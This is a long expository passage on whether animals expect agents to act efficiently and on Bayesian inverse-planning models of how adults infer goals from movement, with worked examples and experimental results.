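Human infants grow up hearing people talk and watching them fetch, carry and open things, so their expectation that others will not waste effort might depend on human company or early language. If animals share the expectation, it cannot depend on language. Animals can also help test motor accounts, because a monkey or a dog often watches people do things that its own body cannot do.

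Suppose a man gets up and walks to the fridge, and a dog lying in the kitchen looks at the fridge before he gets there. The dog may expect him to take the most efficient route to what he wants. It may recognise the movement because it has seen him cross the room hundreds of times. Or it may expect him to go for the same target as last time, by whatever route. Researchers often describe all three as understanding goals, but only the first involves efficiency, and many animal experiments test only whether the animal expects the target to stay the same.

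### Detours with nothing in the way

In 2004 the psychologist Claudia Uller adapted the jumping-circle experiment for four infant chimpanzees, aged five to eleven months. She had retracted an earlier version with adult chimpanzees, in which the trials had varied in length. In the new version she timed every trial with a metronome, and the chimpanzees sat in a high chair or on a caretaker's lap. They watched a block rise over a wall and come down to touch a ball. Then, with the wall gone, the block either made the same jump or went straight to the ball. Each chimpanzee also saw a control version, four to six weeks earlier or later, in which the wall stood behind the block, out of its way. The table gives average looking times in seconds.

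| Where the wall had stood | Same jump | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Between the block and the ball | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Behind the block | 2.7 | 5.7 |

All four chimpanzees looked longer at the jump if the block had earlier needed to clear a wall, and longer at the straight path if it had not. With only four animals, their agreement in one version could be luck, since all four would favour the jump one time in sixteen if each preference were a coin toss. Luck is a less likely explanation for the reversal between the two versions. Human infants did not show this reversal, since those in the 1995 control group looked equally long at both paths.

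Familiarity with the movement can't explain the result, because the chimpanzees already knew the jump, and neither can the target, because the block touched the same ball in every film. The chimpanzees may have expected the block to move efficiently, or they may have had a vaguer expectation that moving things don't usually swerve when nothing is in their way. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of how people and animals attribute life and minds to moving shapes, takes the experiment to show that chimpanzees apply a principle of rationality. Uller more cautiously suggested only that chimpanzees may have a disposition to recognise goals. The four chimpanzees had lived since birth in a laboratory nursery with human caretakers, so we can learn more from the experiment about the role of language than about the role of human company.

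Macaques seem to expect efficiency in fewer situations. Rochat, Serra and colleagues (2008) ran three looking-time experiments in which macaques watched an experimenter's hand. The monkeys looked longer at less efficient actions, but only when they could see the goal and already knew it from experience.

This limit is compatible with the rationality principle, as is the similar limit in three-month-old infants, who also seem to need clear evidence of a goal. But macaques often reach for things and watch other macaques do the same, so they could simply be comparing the hand's path with the paths that hands usually take. Familiarity less easily explains how one-year-old infants can infer a goal they never see and attribute goals to unfamiliar animated shapes. Rochat and colleagues, who include the mirror neuron researcher Vittorio Gallese, regard the macaques' ability as an evolutionary forerunner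 of understanding intentions.

Researchers also have to interpret monkeys' long looks carefully. In *Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins*, monkeys watched one person who always managed to open food containers and another who always failed. They looked longer at the skilful person, even though the unskilled person was wasting her effort. This may be because the monkeys received food only after the skilful person's successes. An experiment on efficiency therefore has to make food equally likely in both test events.

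*Goal attribution to inanimate moving objects by Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)* reports that macaques, too, can recognise when one moving shape is chasing another. A chaser usually stays close to its quarry and turns when the quarry turns, but the macaques did not rely on either cue alone. To recognise a chase, a monkey has to see that one shape keeps heading for the other. It doesn't have to judge whether the chaser is taking the best route, which infants did when the big ball didn't go through a gap it could have used.

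### Which container a person meant to touch

Wood, Glynn and colleagues (2007), in *Perception of Rational, Goal-Directed Action in Nonhuman Primates*, measured animals' choices instead of their looking behavior. A person touched one of two containers that might hold food, and the animal could then go to either. The study tested more than 120 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys), rhesus macaques and chimpanzees (Harvard Gazette, *Primates expect others to act rationally*, 2007). In the first experiment, the person either grasped a container or let a hand flop onto it as if by accident. All three species chose the touched container more often after a grasp. In the second experiment, the person touched the container with an elbow, and the animals chose it more often when the person's hands were full than when they were empty.

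Familiarity with the movement could explain the first result, because primates grasp food themselves and see others grasp it. It explains the second less well, because the person used an elbow both times and the only difference was whether their hands were full. A constant target cannot explain either result, because the animals had not seen the person choose the same container repeatedly. Wood and colleagues concluded that the animals took account of what the person could have done instead, as the rationality principle requires. They also argued that this ability goes back about 40 million years, to an ancestor that tamarins share with apes. A simpler possibility is that animals accustomed to people had learned that a person with full hands will use an elbow to get at things.

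When the person's hands were empty, the animals ignored the elbow touch, much as they ignored the accidental flop. Most infants in the original head-touch study, by contrast, copied the odd method when the adult's hands were free. However, the tasks gave the animals and infants different reasons to pay attention, because a monkey looking for food gains nothing by working out why someone used an elbow.

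One of the researchers was the Harvard psychologist Marc Hauser, whom the university found responsible for eight charges of scientific misconduct in 2010. The container experiments were among three studies questioned. Kumar and Wu report in *Harvard Professor Marc Hauser Replicates Findings in Study Cited in Misconduct Investigation* that Wood learned during the investigation that data were missing and told the journal *Science* in July 2010. The materials from the tamarins and chimpanzees still existed, but only summaries remained for the rhesus macaques. According to Wood's letter to the journal, an internal Harvard examination found that somebody had thrown out the handwritten records by mistake.

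Wood and Hauser then repeated all the rhesus experiments with the same design and population of monkeys. They filmed every trial and had the films scored by people who did not know the condition. *Science* published the results in 2011, and Retraction Watch's *Science publishes replication of Marc Hauser study, says results hold up* (2011) reprints the abstract. The monkeys again chose the touched container reliably after a grasp or an elbow touch with full hands, and chose at random after a flop or an elbow touch with empty hands.

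The blind scoring matters because one accusation against Hauser was that he had bypassed the proper procedures for scoring films. But two of the original researchers ran the repetition, and it covered only one of the three species. The abstract also compares the monkeys' performance after each kind of touch with chance. If they do better than chance after one kind of touch but not after another, the two results may not differ reliably.

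The other studies that supporters of the finding can cite did not repeat the container experiments. An unsigned online list of replications of Hauser's work, *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Nonhuman Animal Perception*, counts Rochat's looking-time study as a replication of those experiments, along with studies of imitation in dogs and human-raised chimpanzees. These studies tested related ideas with other methods, so their results could all be correct even if rhesus macaques paid no attention to a person's elbow.

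Other choice experiments show animals using the situation to interpret what a person does. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, compared how Tonkean macaques reacted to a person who could give them food but would not, and to one who tried to but was blocked by a barrier. The monkeys responded differently to the two, as chimpanzees and capuchins had in earlier studies. This suggests that they understand how a barrier limits what someone can do. But a person teasing a monkey moves differently from one trying to help it, so the monkeys may have responded to the movements.

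*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a man made the same movement for different apparent reasons. He sat on a stool and fed a chimpanzee, which had earlier received food from a second bucket a few metres away. When he stood up and turned toward that bucket, chimpanzees ran ahead to it. They stayed where they were for longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie in the same direction, or if someone had thrown him a clipboard that landed short. They seem to have inferred a different goal from the same movement, although the noise or the falling clipboard might also have distracted them for a moment. The man would have gone the same way for either goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether chimpanzees expect him to take an efficient route.

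Results on intentions vary between species and tasks, and Pretot (2018) describes the evidence from primates as mixed.

### The same object or the same place

In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions* (2014), Fumihiro Kano and Josep Call gave 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans the gaze task that Cannon and Woodward had used with infants. The apes saw a hand grasp one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. When the hand reached again, the apes looked ahead to the object it had grasped before rather than to that object's old location. They did not make this prediction when a mechanical claw replaced the hand.

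Like Woodward's looking-time task, this one tests whether the apes expect a constant target, not whether they expect efficient action. They expected a constant target only from a hand, which is more familiar to them than a claw and more like their own. According to APS's *Great Apes Share Our Ability to Predict Goal-Oriented Actions*, the pattern held across the ape species and resembled that of human infants, so Kano and Call concluded that apes and humans share this ability. The comparison became less secure in 2019, when Ganglmayer and colleagues repeated the infant task and found that infants tended to look to the old place. Apes may be better at the task than one-year-old humans, or the ape result might not be replicated in a study of that scale.

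In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, macaques did Woodward's looking-time task. They looked for an average of 2.99 seconds when a person reached for a new object and 2.79 seconds when she reached for the same object as before. The standard deviations were about 2.6 seconds, roughly thirteen times the difference. The effect became statistically reliable (p = 0.026) after the researchers adjusted for the monkeys' greater interest in one set of objects, but it was not reliable in either of the two species alone. This is weak evidence that macaques expect a person to keep reaching for the same object, and the experiment did not test whether they expect her to reach for it efficiently.

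Two studies of dogs had different results. *Do dogs preferentially encode the identity of the target object* adapted Kano and Call's task, and the dogs' first looks did not go to the object the hand had grasped before. In *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, dogs looked longer at an actor's earlier target after the objects had changed places and before the actor turned toward either one. The first study recorded where a dog looked first, while the second measured how it divided its looking time, so a dog that glanced at the other object before settling on the old target could fail the first test and pass the second. The films also differed, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the different results.

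### Copying an odd method

Some researchers have adapted the infants' head-touch task for animals. *What's Special about Human Imitation* discusses the infant study alongside a 2007 experiment in which David Buttelmann and colleagues tested chimpanzees raised by people. A person worked several devices with an unusual body part, such as a foot or the forehead, while their hands were either free or occupied. The chimpanzees copied the unusual method more often when the person's hands were free.

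*What's Special about Human Imitation* treats such selective copying as a response to something the observer cannot see, such as an intention or a cause. Familiarity alone would not explain the difference, because using a foot was equally odd whether the person's hands were free or not. Expecting the target to stay the same would not help a chimpanzee choose between its hand and its foot. But as with infants, whatever occupied the person's hands could also have drawn attention away from the foot. People had also raised these chimpanzees, so the experiment can't show whether the ability would develop without human company.

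Friederike Range and colleagues reported a similar result with pet dogs the same year, in *Selective Imitation in Domestic Dogs*. The dogs watched another dog pull a wooden rod with its paw to get food, although dogs usually prefer to use their mouths. Most of the observers copied the paw action when the demonstrator's mouth was empty, but used their own mouths when the demonstrator had a ball in its mouth. This resembled the infants' response to free and occupied hands, but the ball may have distracted some of the dogs from the paw. In 2011 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues could not repeat the finding, so it is poor evidence that dogs judge whether another dog's method was efficient.

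### Watching actions the animal cannot perform

Rhesus macaques cannot throw, because they lack the necessary anatomy and brain structures. On a strict motor account, they should therefore make little sense of a person about to throw a stone. Wood, Glynn and Hauser tested this with free-ranging macaques in *The uniquely human capacity to throw evolved from a non-throwing primate* (2007). Pincock's *Rock the Monkey* describes how Wood spent a couple of months on an island off Puerto Rico pretending to throw rocks at them.

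The monkeys treated the throwing movement as a threat. Their reaction depended on the speed and direction of the arm, where the thrower was looking, and what was in the hand, all of which affect whether a throw is dangerous. They may have learned to respond to these features from experience. Because the monkeys cannot throw, the result counts against the strict motor account. It does not support the rationality principle, since the experiment did not compare an efficient throw with a wasteful one.

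Dogs provide a similar test, because they cannot grasp with fingers and do not walk on two legs, but pet dogs see people do both every day. Adult dogs also have a fully developed motor system, unlike young infants, so immaturity would not explain a failure to predict. *Dogs Rely On Visual Cues Rather Than On Effector-Specific Movement Representations* separated the effects of what dogs have seen from the effects of what they can do, and concluded that their predictions about people depend more on what they have seen. This favours an explanation based on familiarity with the movements over one based on motor resonance, but the study again did not test the role of efficiency.

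In *Action Categorization in Rhesus Monkeys*, Nelissen and Vanduffel (2017) trained macaques to sort films of hands into grasping and other actions. The monkeys could then sort many new films of people and other monkeys, but they failed when something other than a living hand did the grasping. They had apparently learned what grasping hands look like, since a general idea of grasping as a way to get hold of an object should have covered those films as well.

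Of these experiments, Uller's comes closest to testing whether an animal expects something that moves quite unlike itself to act efficiently. A block gliding over a wall has no limbs for a chimpanzee to match with its own, and whether the jump is efficient depends only on the wall. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat this one with more chimpanzees that had spent less time around people.

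## Bayesian inverse planning and adult judgments

A long look can show that an infant or a chimpanzee finds an action odd, but not how odd, or how sure the viewer was beforehand. Adults can rate their expectations numerically, for example by judging one destination twice as likely as another, and can revise those ratings with every step an agent takes. Researchers can use these ratings to test whether a mathematical version of the rationality principle predicts how confident people will be as well as which goal they will name.

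In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed a Bayesian version of the teleological stance. They called it inverse planning by analogy with vision, because an observer works back from actions to goals as a viewer works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Computer scientists had already written programs that inferred goals from actions, some by assuming that agents act rationally, but had not compared the results with people's judgments.

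### The cost of reaching a goal

The agent in these experiments is a dot that moves around a maze seen from above. The maze is a grid of squares, and at each moment the dot can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall doesn't block. A straight move costs 1 and a diagonal move costs √2 (about 1.41), in proportion to its length. Staying put also costs 1, so the agent has a reason to keep moving until it reaches its goal, when the costs stop.

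Mathematicians call a problem of this form a Markov decision problem. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the result and cost of each action. In golf, for example, the state includes the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every stroke has a cost of 1. Unlike the dot's moves in the maze, which always succeed, a golf shot may land in the wrong place.

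To judge how sensible a move is, the observer needs to know how far each square is from the goal. Let C(s) be the cost of the best plan from square s. It is 0 at the goal itself, and everywhere else

C(s) = the smallest value, over all available moves a, of c(a) + C(s′)

where c(a) is the cost of the move and s′ is the square it leads to. A computer can solve this by starting with rough guesses and correcting them repeatedly until they stop changing. The square beside the goal gets a cost of 1, the one beyond it gets 2, and a square just behind a wall gets a high cost even if it is close to the goal in a straight line.

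This calculation is a planner because it gives the best move from every square. A person walking through the maze probably would not reason this way, so an observer who used such a calculation could predict the walker's moves without reproducing the walker's reasoning.

### Agents who sometimes choose badly

If agents always took the best route, a single wasted step would rule out every goal. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier version of this work, therefore adopted a "soft" rationality principle, in which better moves are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The probability that an agent with goal g makes move a from square s is

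P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × T(a)) / sum of exp(−β × T(b)) over all available moves b

where T(a) = c(a) + C(s′) is the total cost of making the move and then continuing to the goal. This formula is called the softmax rule. The determinism parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 all moves are equally likely, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to always making the best one.

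Suppose the goal is five squares to the east across an open floor. The total cost is 5 for stepping east, 5.83 for stepping north-east, 6 for standing still and 7 for stepping west. With all nine options included, the agent steps east 21% of the time at β = 0.5, 34% at β = 1 and 60% at β = 2.

These figures use the cost of the best plan. An agent that sometimes chooses badly now will also do so later, so the average cost of its journey will be higher. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) therefore replaces C(s) with the expected cost for an agent that keeps following the softmax rule.

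### Working back from a detour to a goal

The observer combines the planner with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. The last term is the prior, or how likely each goal was before the agent moved. The other term comes from the softmax rule.

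In a simple example, an agent starts on one side of a wall, with goals A and B on the other side. The wall has a gap, but the agent walks round the end instead. Both routes to A take 10 steps, while the route to B takes 12 steps round the end and 10 through the gap. The full model applies the softmax rule at every square, but the arithmetic is simpler if the whole route counts as one choice.

An agent going to A has no reason to prefer either route, so it walks round the wall with probability 0.5. An agent going to B with β = 1 does so with probability

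exp(−12) / (exp(−12) + exp(−10)) ≈ 0.12

If the two goals were equally likely at the start, then after the detour

P(A) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.81

The detour is as good a route to A as the gap but a poor route to B, so taking it is evidence for A. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have had to walk round it whatever its goal, and the probability of A would have stayed at 0.5. As *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) points out, an action is informative only relative to what the agent could have done instead. The alternatives are obvious in the maze, but in everyday life an observer has to think of them herself.

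The inference also depends on the prior. If this agent goes to B four times out of five, the same detour raises the probability of A from 0.2 to only 0.51.

The observer can now predict what the agent will do next. She works out how likely each future action would be under each goal, and averages the results according to how likely the goals are:

P(next actions | past actions, maze) = sum over goals of P(next actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | past actions, maze)

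Suppose the path forks beyond the wall, and the A branch has a cost 2 lower than the B branch for an agent going to A, and 2 higher for an agent going to B. An agent going to A takes the A branch with probability 0.881, and one going to B takes it by mistake with probability 0.119. The predicted probability of the A branch is therefore 0.807 × 0.881 + 0.193 × 0.119, or about 0.73. An observer who settled on A as the goal would predict the A branch with probability 0.88, which is too confident because it ignores the chance that the goal is B.

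The value of β affects every step of this reasoning.

| β | Chance of walking round the wall if the goal is B | Probability of A after the detour | Predicted probability of the A branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

When a careful agent takes a path that would be a detour on the way to B, an observer can almost rule out B as its goal. The same path reveals little about a careless agent's goal, because the agent might have been going to B and chosen badly.

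### Three kinds of goal and a shortcut

An observer's inferences depend on the prior over goals as well as the planner, because people's goals can be more complicated than reaching a single place. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished one errand and be starting the next. They built three models with the same planner but different priors over goals.

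In the *fixed-goal model*, the agent has a single destination. Any departure from the shortest path has to be noise, so the model can only explain the woman's turn with a low β. In the *changing-goal model*, the agent may pick a new goal after each step, with probability γ. In the *subgoal model*, the agent may plan to pass through another place on the way to its final goal, and the parameter κ sets how likely this is.

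Baker and colleagues also tested a last-movement heuristic, which uses only the agent's latest step and treats the goal that step best serves as the most likely. Other researchers had proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise purposeful movement. The heuristic is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, because if an agent picks a new goal after every step, its earlier steps are not useful evidence of its current goal.

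The agent from the worked example shows how the models differ. After its detour, it takes a step that suits A and B equally well, then turns toward B, a choice whose cost is 2 lower for B than for A. The table gives the probability that the goal is A at each point, with β = 1 and each choice treated as a single step.

| Model | After the detour | After the ambiguous step | After the turn toward B |
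|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Changing goals (γ = 0.25) | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Last-movement heuristic | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The fixed-goal model gives the detour as much weight as the turn, no matter how long ago the detour happened. The heuristic ignores the detour as soon as the agent takes another step. The changing-goal model falls between the two because it gradually gives old evidence less weight.

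### Judging goals as the agent moves

In the first experiment, 16 people watched films of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. Goals A and B were in the two right-hand corners, and goal C was in one of four other places. A wall, either solid or with a gap, rose from the bottom edge. The experimenters said that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal, and that they could not pass through walls. There were 99 films, and each stopped before the alien reached a goal. A trail showed where the alien had been. Participants chose the most likely goal, then rated how likely the other two were compared with it, from equally likely to extremely unlikely.

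People's ratings changed much as expected from the worked example. When the wall was solid, they rated A and B about equally until the alien had passed it, because until then the shortest path to both was the same. When there was a gap and the alien walked round the wall anyway, they rated B as less likely while it was still going round. If it then turned toward B, they quickly switched to B.

Baker and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the participants' average ratings. They repeatedly fitted β, γ and κ to one random part of the data and measured the correlation on the rest, so that a model would not score higher merely because it was flexible. The table gives the average correlations for all three experiments.

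| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last-movement heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the changing-goal model did best. It considers the whole path, but it beat the heuristic, which considers only the last step, by just 0.01 (p = 0.032).

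One reason is that most of the films were easy, so all four models gave similar answers for them. When an agent takes the shortest path to one goal, every step fits that goal, so its latest step supports the same conclusion as its whole history.

The other reason is that the heuristic contains a planner. It scores the latest step using the same costs and softmax rule as the other models, so it takes account of walls. A step that increases the straight-line distance to B still counts as a move toward B if it leads to the only way around the wall. The comparison therefore tests whether people remember an agent's earlier steps, not whether they need a planner to interpret them. None of the three experiments included a competing model without a planner, such as a rule that extends the dot's current direction in a straight line.

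The films that separated the heuristic from the changing-goal model all had a gap in the wall and stopped after the tenth or eleventh step. By the tenth step, the alien's latest movement suited A and B equally well, but its earlier route did not. When it had walked round the wall instead of using the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal ratings. People still favoured A when the eleventh step was also ambiguous, and the heuristic's ratings stayed about equal.

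If the eleventh step went clearly toward B, people switched their judgment to B. The heuristic did too, but the fixed-goal model still favoured A, because one step could not outweigh the evidence from the whole walk round the wall. The subgoal model shifted only weakly toward B. Only the changing-goal model matched people's judgments in both cases.

All of the heuristic's large errors occur on these few films. They are stronger evidence against the heuristic than the difference in correlations, because no value of β lets it favour A after an ambiguous step. People evidently use an agent's earlier choices, including its decision to ignore a gap.

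Because the correlations use ratings averaged across participants, they don't show that each participant reasoned in probabilities. If ten people were certain of A and six were certain of B, the average would look like moderate confidence in A, even though no one was moderately confident. The models' success with fine gradations of confidence would be more convincing if individual ratings showed the same gradations.

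### Judging earlier goals in hindsight

The second experiment used the same mazes with 16 new participants, who saw the alien's whole path. The experimenters then marked an earlier point on the path and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. An observer who believes that agents stick to one goal should give the same answer for every point, because the end of the path shows where the alien was going all along.

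People's answers changed from point to point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models cannot reproduce this, and their correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.58. The changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91. In their 2007 report of the first two experiments, Baker and colleagues add that the hindsight ratings correlated at 0.89 with the ratings the first group gave during the journey, so knowing how the path ended made fairly little difference to what people thought the alien had wanted earlier.

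However, the question may have encouraged such answers, because asking what an alien had in mind at one moment suggests that it might have had something else in mind at another. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum acknowledge that the task may have led people to infer more changes of goal. How badly the subgoal model fails also depends on details. In the 2007 paper, a version of it correlated with the hindsight ratings at 0.78, still well below the changing-goal model.

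The best-fitting values of β were lower than in the first experiment, as though people now thought the aliens were more erratic. This may be because the new instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. People may also have been less sure of their own judgments, which would lower the fitted β too, since a low β spreads the probabilities out. The fitted value therefore doesn't show how rational people believe agents to be.

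### Predicting a route from a new starting point

In the first two experiments, people inferred goals. To test whether people use inferred goals to predict actions, Baker and his colleagues had run a smaller experiment in 2005, with a mouse in place of the aliens. Sixteen people, who had learned that the mouse generally took a fairly direct path, watched it run to a piece of cheese from four starting points. It took a fairly direct path in one condition, but in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. After each run, participants rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point.

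After the first run, which was identical in both conditions, people expected the direct path. Those who saw the mouse return to the unmarked spot became more confident with each run that it would go there again. Baker and colleagues explain this as a shift between two hypotheses. A simple goal is more likely in advance, but repeated detours are much more likely if the goal is to reach the cheese by way of that spot.

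They also gave the model a version of the films from the 1995 infant experiment. When the agent had previously curved around an obstacle, the model assigned a much higher probability to the straight path once the obstacle was gone. When the agent had curved for no reason, the model assigned the two paths about equal probability, as the control infants seemed to do. Gergely had suggested that those infants could find no goal in the pointless jump. The model suggests instead that they inferred a goal that included the curved route, which made the curve as likely as the straight path. This explanation works less well for Liu and Spelke's six-month-olds. They had also watched needless jumps but expected an efficient one when a barrier appeared, whereas an agent whose goal included a high jump should have kept jumping high.

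The third experiment in the 2009 paper tested the same kind of prediction more thoroughly. Its 23 participants watched the same alien travel to a marked goal four times. After each journey, they rated two possible routes from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other passed through a spot where the alien might have had a subgoal. Across eight conditions, the experimenters varied whether the earlier paths were direct, whether a wall stood in the way, and how far the possible subgoal was from the final goal.

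When the alien curved only to get past a wall, people expected it to go straight from the new starting point. When it repeatedly detoured to the same spot, they came to expect it to detour there again. Their confidence grew faster when the detour was longer, because a long detour is harder to explain as accidental straying from a direct route.

The same reasoning explains why the subgoal model doesn't treat every bend in a path as intentional, even though enough subgoals could explain any path perfectly. The model divides the prior probability of a subgoal among up to 136 squares in the maze. Each possible subgoal therefore starts out unlikely, and only a long or repeated detour makes one believable.

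The subgoal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, so its predictions were unrelated to the ratings. An extended version of the changing-goal model could learn that the alien sometimes went to each place, but not that it visited one before the other, and its correlation was only 0.54.

This result shows only that the model captured the pattern of people's ratings, not their exact values, because Baker and colleagues passed its predictions through an S-shaped curve before comparing them with the ratings. It is still the most relevant result for action prediction, because people had never seen the alien take a path from the new starting point and so couldn't predict its movements from memory alone.

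### Choosing the right model for the occasion

The changing-goal model fit adults' judgments best in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model fit best in the third. A critic could object that anyone with several models can always find one that fits. Baker and colleagues reply that people choose between kinds of goal the same way they choose between goals, by asking which best explains what they have seen.

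To test this, they calculated how likely the aliens' paths were under each model, without using the participants' ratings. The paths were most probable under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third. In each experiment, the same model also best predicted people's judgments.

The model that best explained the aliens' paths also best predicted people's ratings, but the other models ranked differently on the two measures. In the first experiment, the last-movement heuristic explained the paths worst, slightly worse than even the fixed-goal model, yet it was the second-best predictor of the ratings. The researchers also designed the paths, so an ideal learner's preference for one model reflects their choices. The analysis makes it plausible that people adapt their assumptions to the agent, but the experiments didn't test how they do so.

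### What the participants and models already knew

An observer has much more information in the maze than in most situations. Participants could see every wall and marked goal. The models were given the same information and assume that the agent has it too. To interpret the actions of an agent that has overlooked a wall, an observer would need a model of the agent's beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later provided one.

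The models also start with the correct cost of every move, but nobody told the participants that longer paths take more effort or that the aliens chose moves according to their costs. Baker and colleagues think people already make these assumptions, but they did not test this separately. Distance is a reasonable measure of effort for a dot on a flat grid, but it would be a poor one for a person deciding whether to climb over a table. In the infant version of the model, observers have to consider both the costs of actions and the value of goals.

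The experimenters told participants that the dots were intelligent agents, so the experiments can't show how people decide that something has goals in the first place, which infants seem to do without being told. The experimenters also asked participants about goals, so the results don't show whether people think about goals spontaneously. All 55 participants came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's volunteer pool.

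The winning model fitted best with β = 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, but its predictions remained good across a wide range of values, which makes the freedom to adjust β less of a concern. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) presents a more recent model of how people learn from others. It set β to 0.5 in advance and kept it there in four experiments, without adjusting it to fit people's behaviour.

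### From dots to bodies

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) extended inverse planning from dots to agents with bodies, whose movements take effort and can knock things over. The model plans hand movements and simulates what gravity will do to nearby objects. It sometimes finds plans that use gravity, such as pulling out one block so that those above it fall into place. The probability of a plan again decreases exponentially with its cost, which is now the kinetic energy of the movements.

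In the first experiment, 60 people saw arrangements of toy blocks. In some trials they saw an agent's first action and judged which of two structures it was trying to build. In others they saw the finished structure and judged which of two first actions the agent had taken. The model's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.88.

Shah and colleagues compared their full model with several simple rules that measured only how far the blocks would have to move, without a planner or a representation of a body. The maze experiments lacked this kind of comparison. The simple rules predicted people's judgments significantly less well than the full model. So did a standard robot planner that ignored gravity, which suggests that people's idea of an efficient action includes what objects will do by themselves. The full model also did better than ChatGPT 5.0, though newer AI systems might do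 better than ChatGPT 5.0 did.

The model also predicted response times, with people answering faster when it assigned much more probability to one option than to the other (r = −0.54). In another experiment, 60 people rated how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. The model correctly predicted that they would consider wooden platforms harder to cross than stone ones, because wooden platforms are lighter and tip over more easily. This experiment directly tested whether people could estimate how difficult an action would be for an agent, which the maze experiments had only assumed.

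### Whose planner the observer uses

Rebecca Saxe and her colleagues, who designed the maze models, conclude that their results fit both simulation theory and the view that people rely on a theory of how minds work. An observer could infer a goal from a path using either a theory of efficient action or her own ability to plan. The team had originally set out to formalise a theory of how minds work, and Saxe had argued against simulation theory four years earlier.

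Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum propose a way to test whether people interpret others' actions using their own planning or a theory of efficient action. Researchers could measure how people choose routes through the mazes themselves, then use those choices in place of the model's planner to predict how the same people will interpret an alien's movements. Someone who tends to overlook gaps in walls would see little significance in an alien overlooking one if she relied on her own planning. If she relied on a theory of efficient action, she might notice the missed gap and draw the usual conclusion about the alien's goal. The test requires participants who plan differently from one another and mazes difficult enough to reveal those differences. In a maze with one wall and one gap, nearly everyone would take the same route, so the two accounts would predict the same ratings.

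## Models of limited planners and of mental shortcuts

The maze models assume that an agent knows where every wall is, that a given step takes every agent the same effort, and that the agent can work out its whole route before setting off. But the man in the kitchen may not have seen the chair, may have a bad knee, or may remember only at the fridge that his glass is upstairs. Researchers have since built models that allow for false beliefs, differences in effort between agents, and short-sighted plans.

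### False beliefs and personal costs

*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) started by modeling how people infer an agent's beliefs. In 2017, Baker and colleagues published a fuller model that infers what an agent believes, wants and can see together. In their task, a student crosses a campus to buy lunch from a food truck. The trucks move around, and the student can't see every parking spot from where he starts.

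Suppose there are three trucks, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but only two parking spots. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round a corner, finds the Lebanese truck there and goes back to buy Korean food. He would have stopped at the first truck if he liked Korean food best, and stayed at the second if he preferred Lebanese. So he probably wanted Mexican food and thought that truck might be round the corner. An observer can work this out even though the Mexican truck never appears.

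The calculation is the same as in the maze, with beliefs added:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The planner now finds the best action given what the student believes about the campus, and those beliefs change when he sees something new. The observer has to infer belief and desire together, because the walk round the corner makes sense only if the student wanted Mexican food and thought he might find it there.

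In the naive utility calculus, proposed by Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, an observer weighs reward against cost, as ten-month-olds seemed to do, and allows both to differ from person to person. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the group's tasks, in which an astronaut crosses coloured terrain to a space station and can pick up care packages on the way. Participants watch the route and judge how costly each terrain is for the astronaut and how much each package is worth.

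If the astronaut walks over five yellow squares to avoid three purple ones, then 3 × C(purple) > 5 × C(yellow), so crossing a purple square must take more than 1.67 times as much effort as crossing a yellow one. If the astronaut also ignores a package that lies on purple ground, the package isn't worth the effort of the trip. But an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether the package is worth little or the trip takes a lot of effort.

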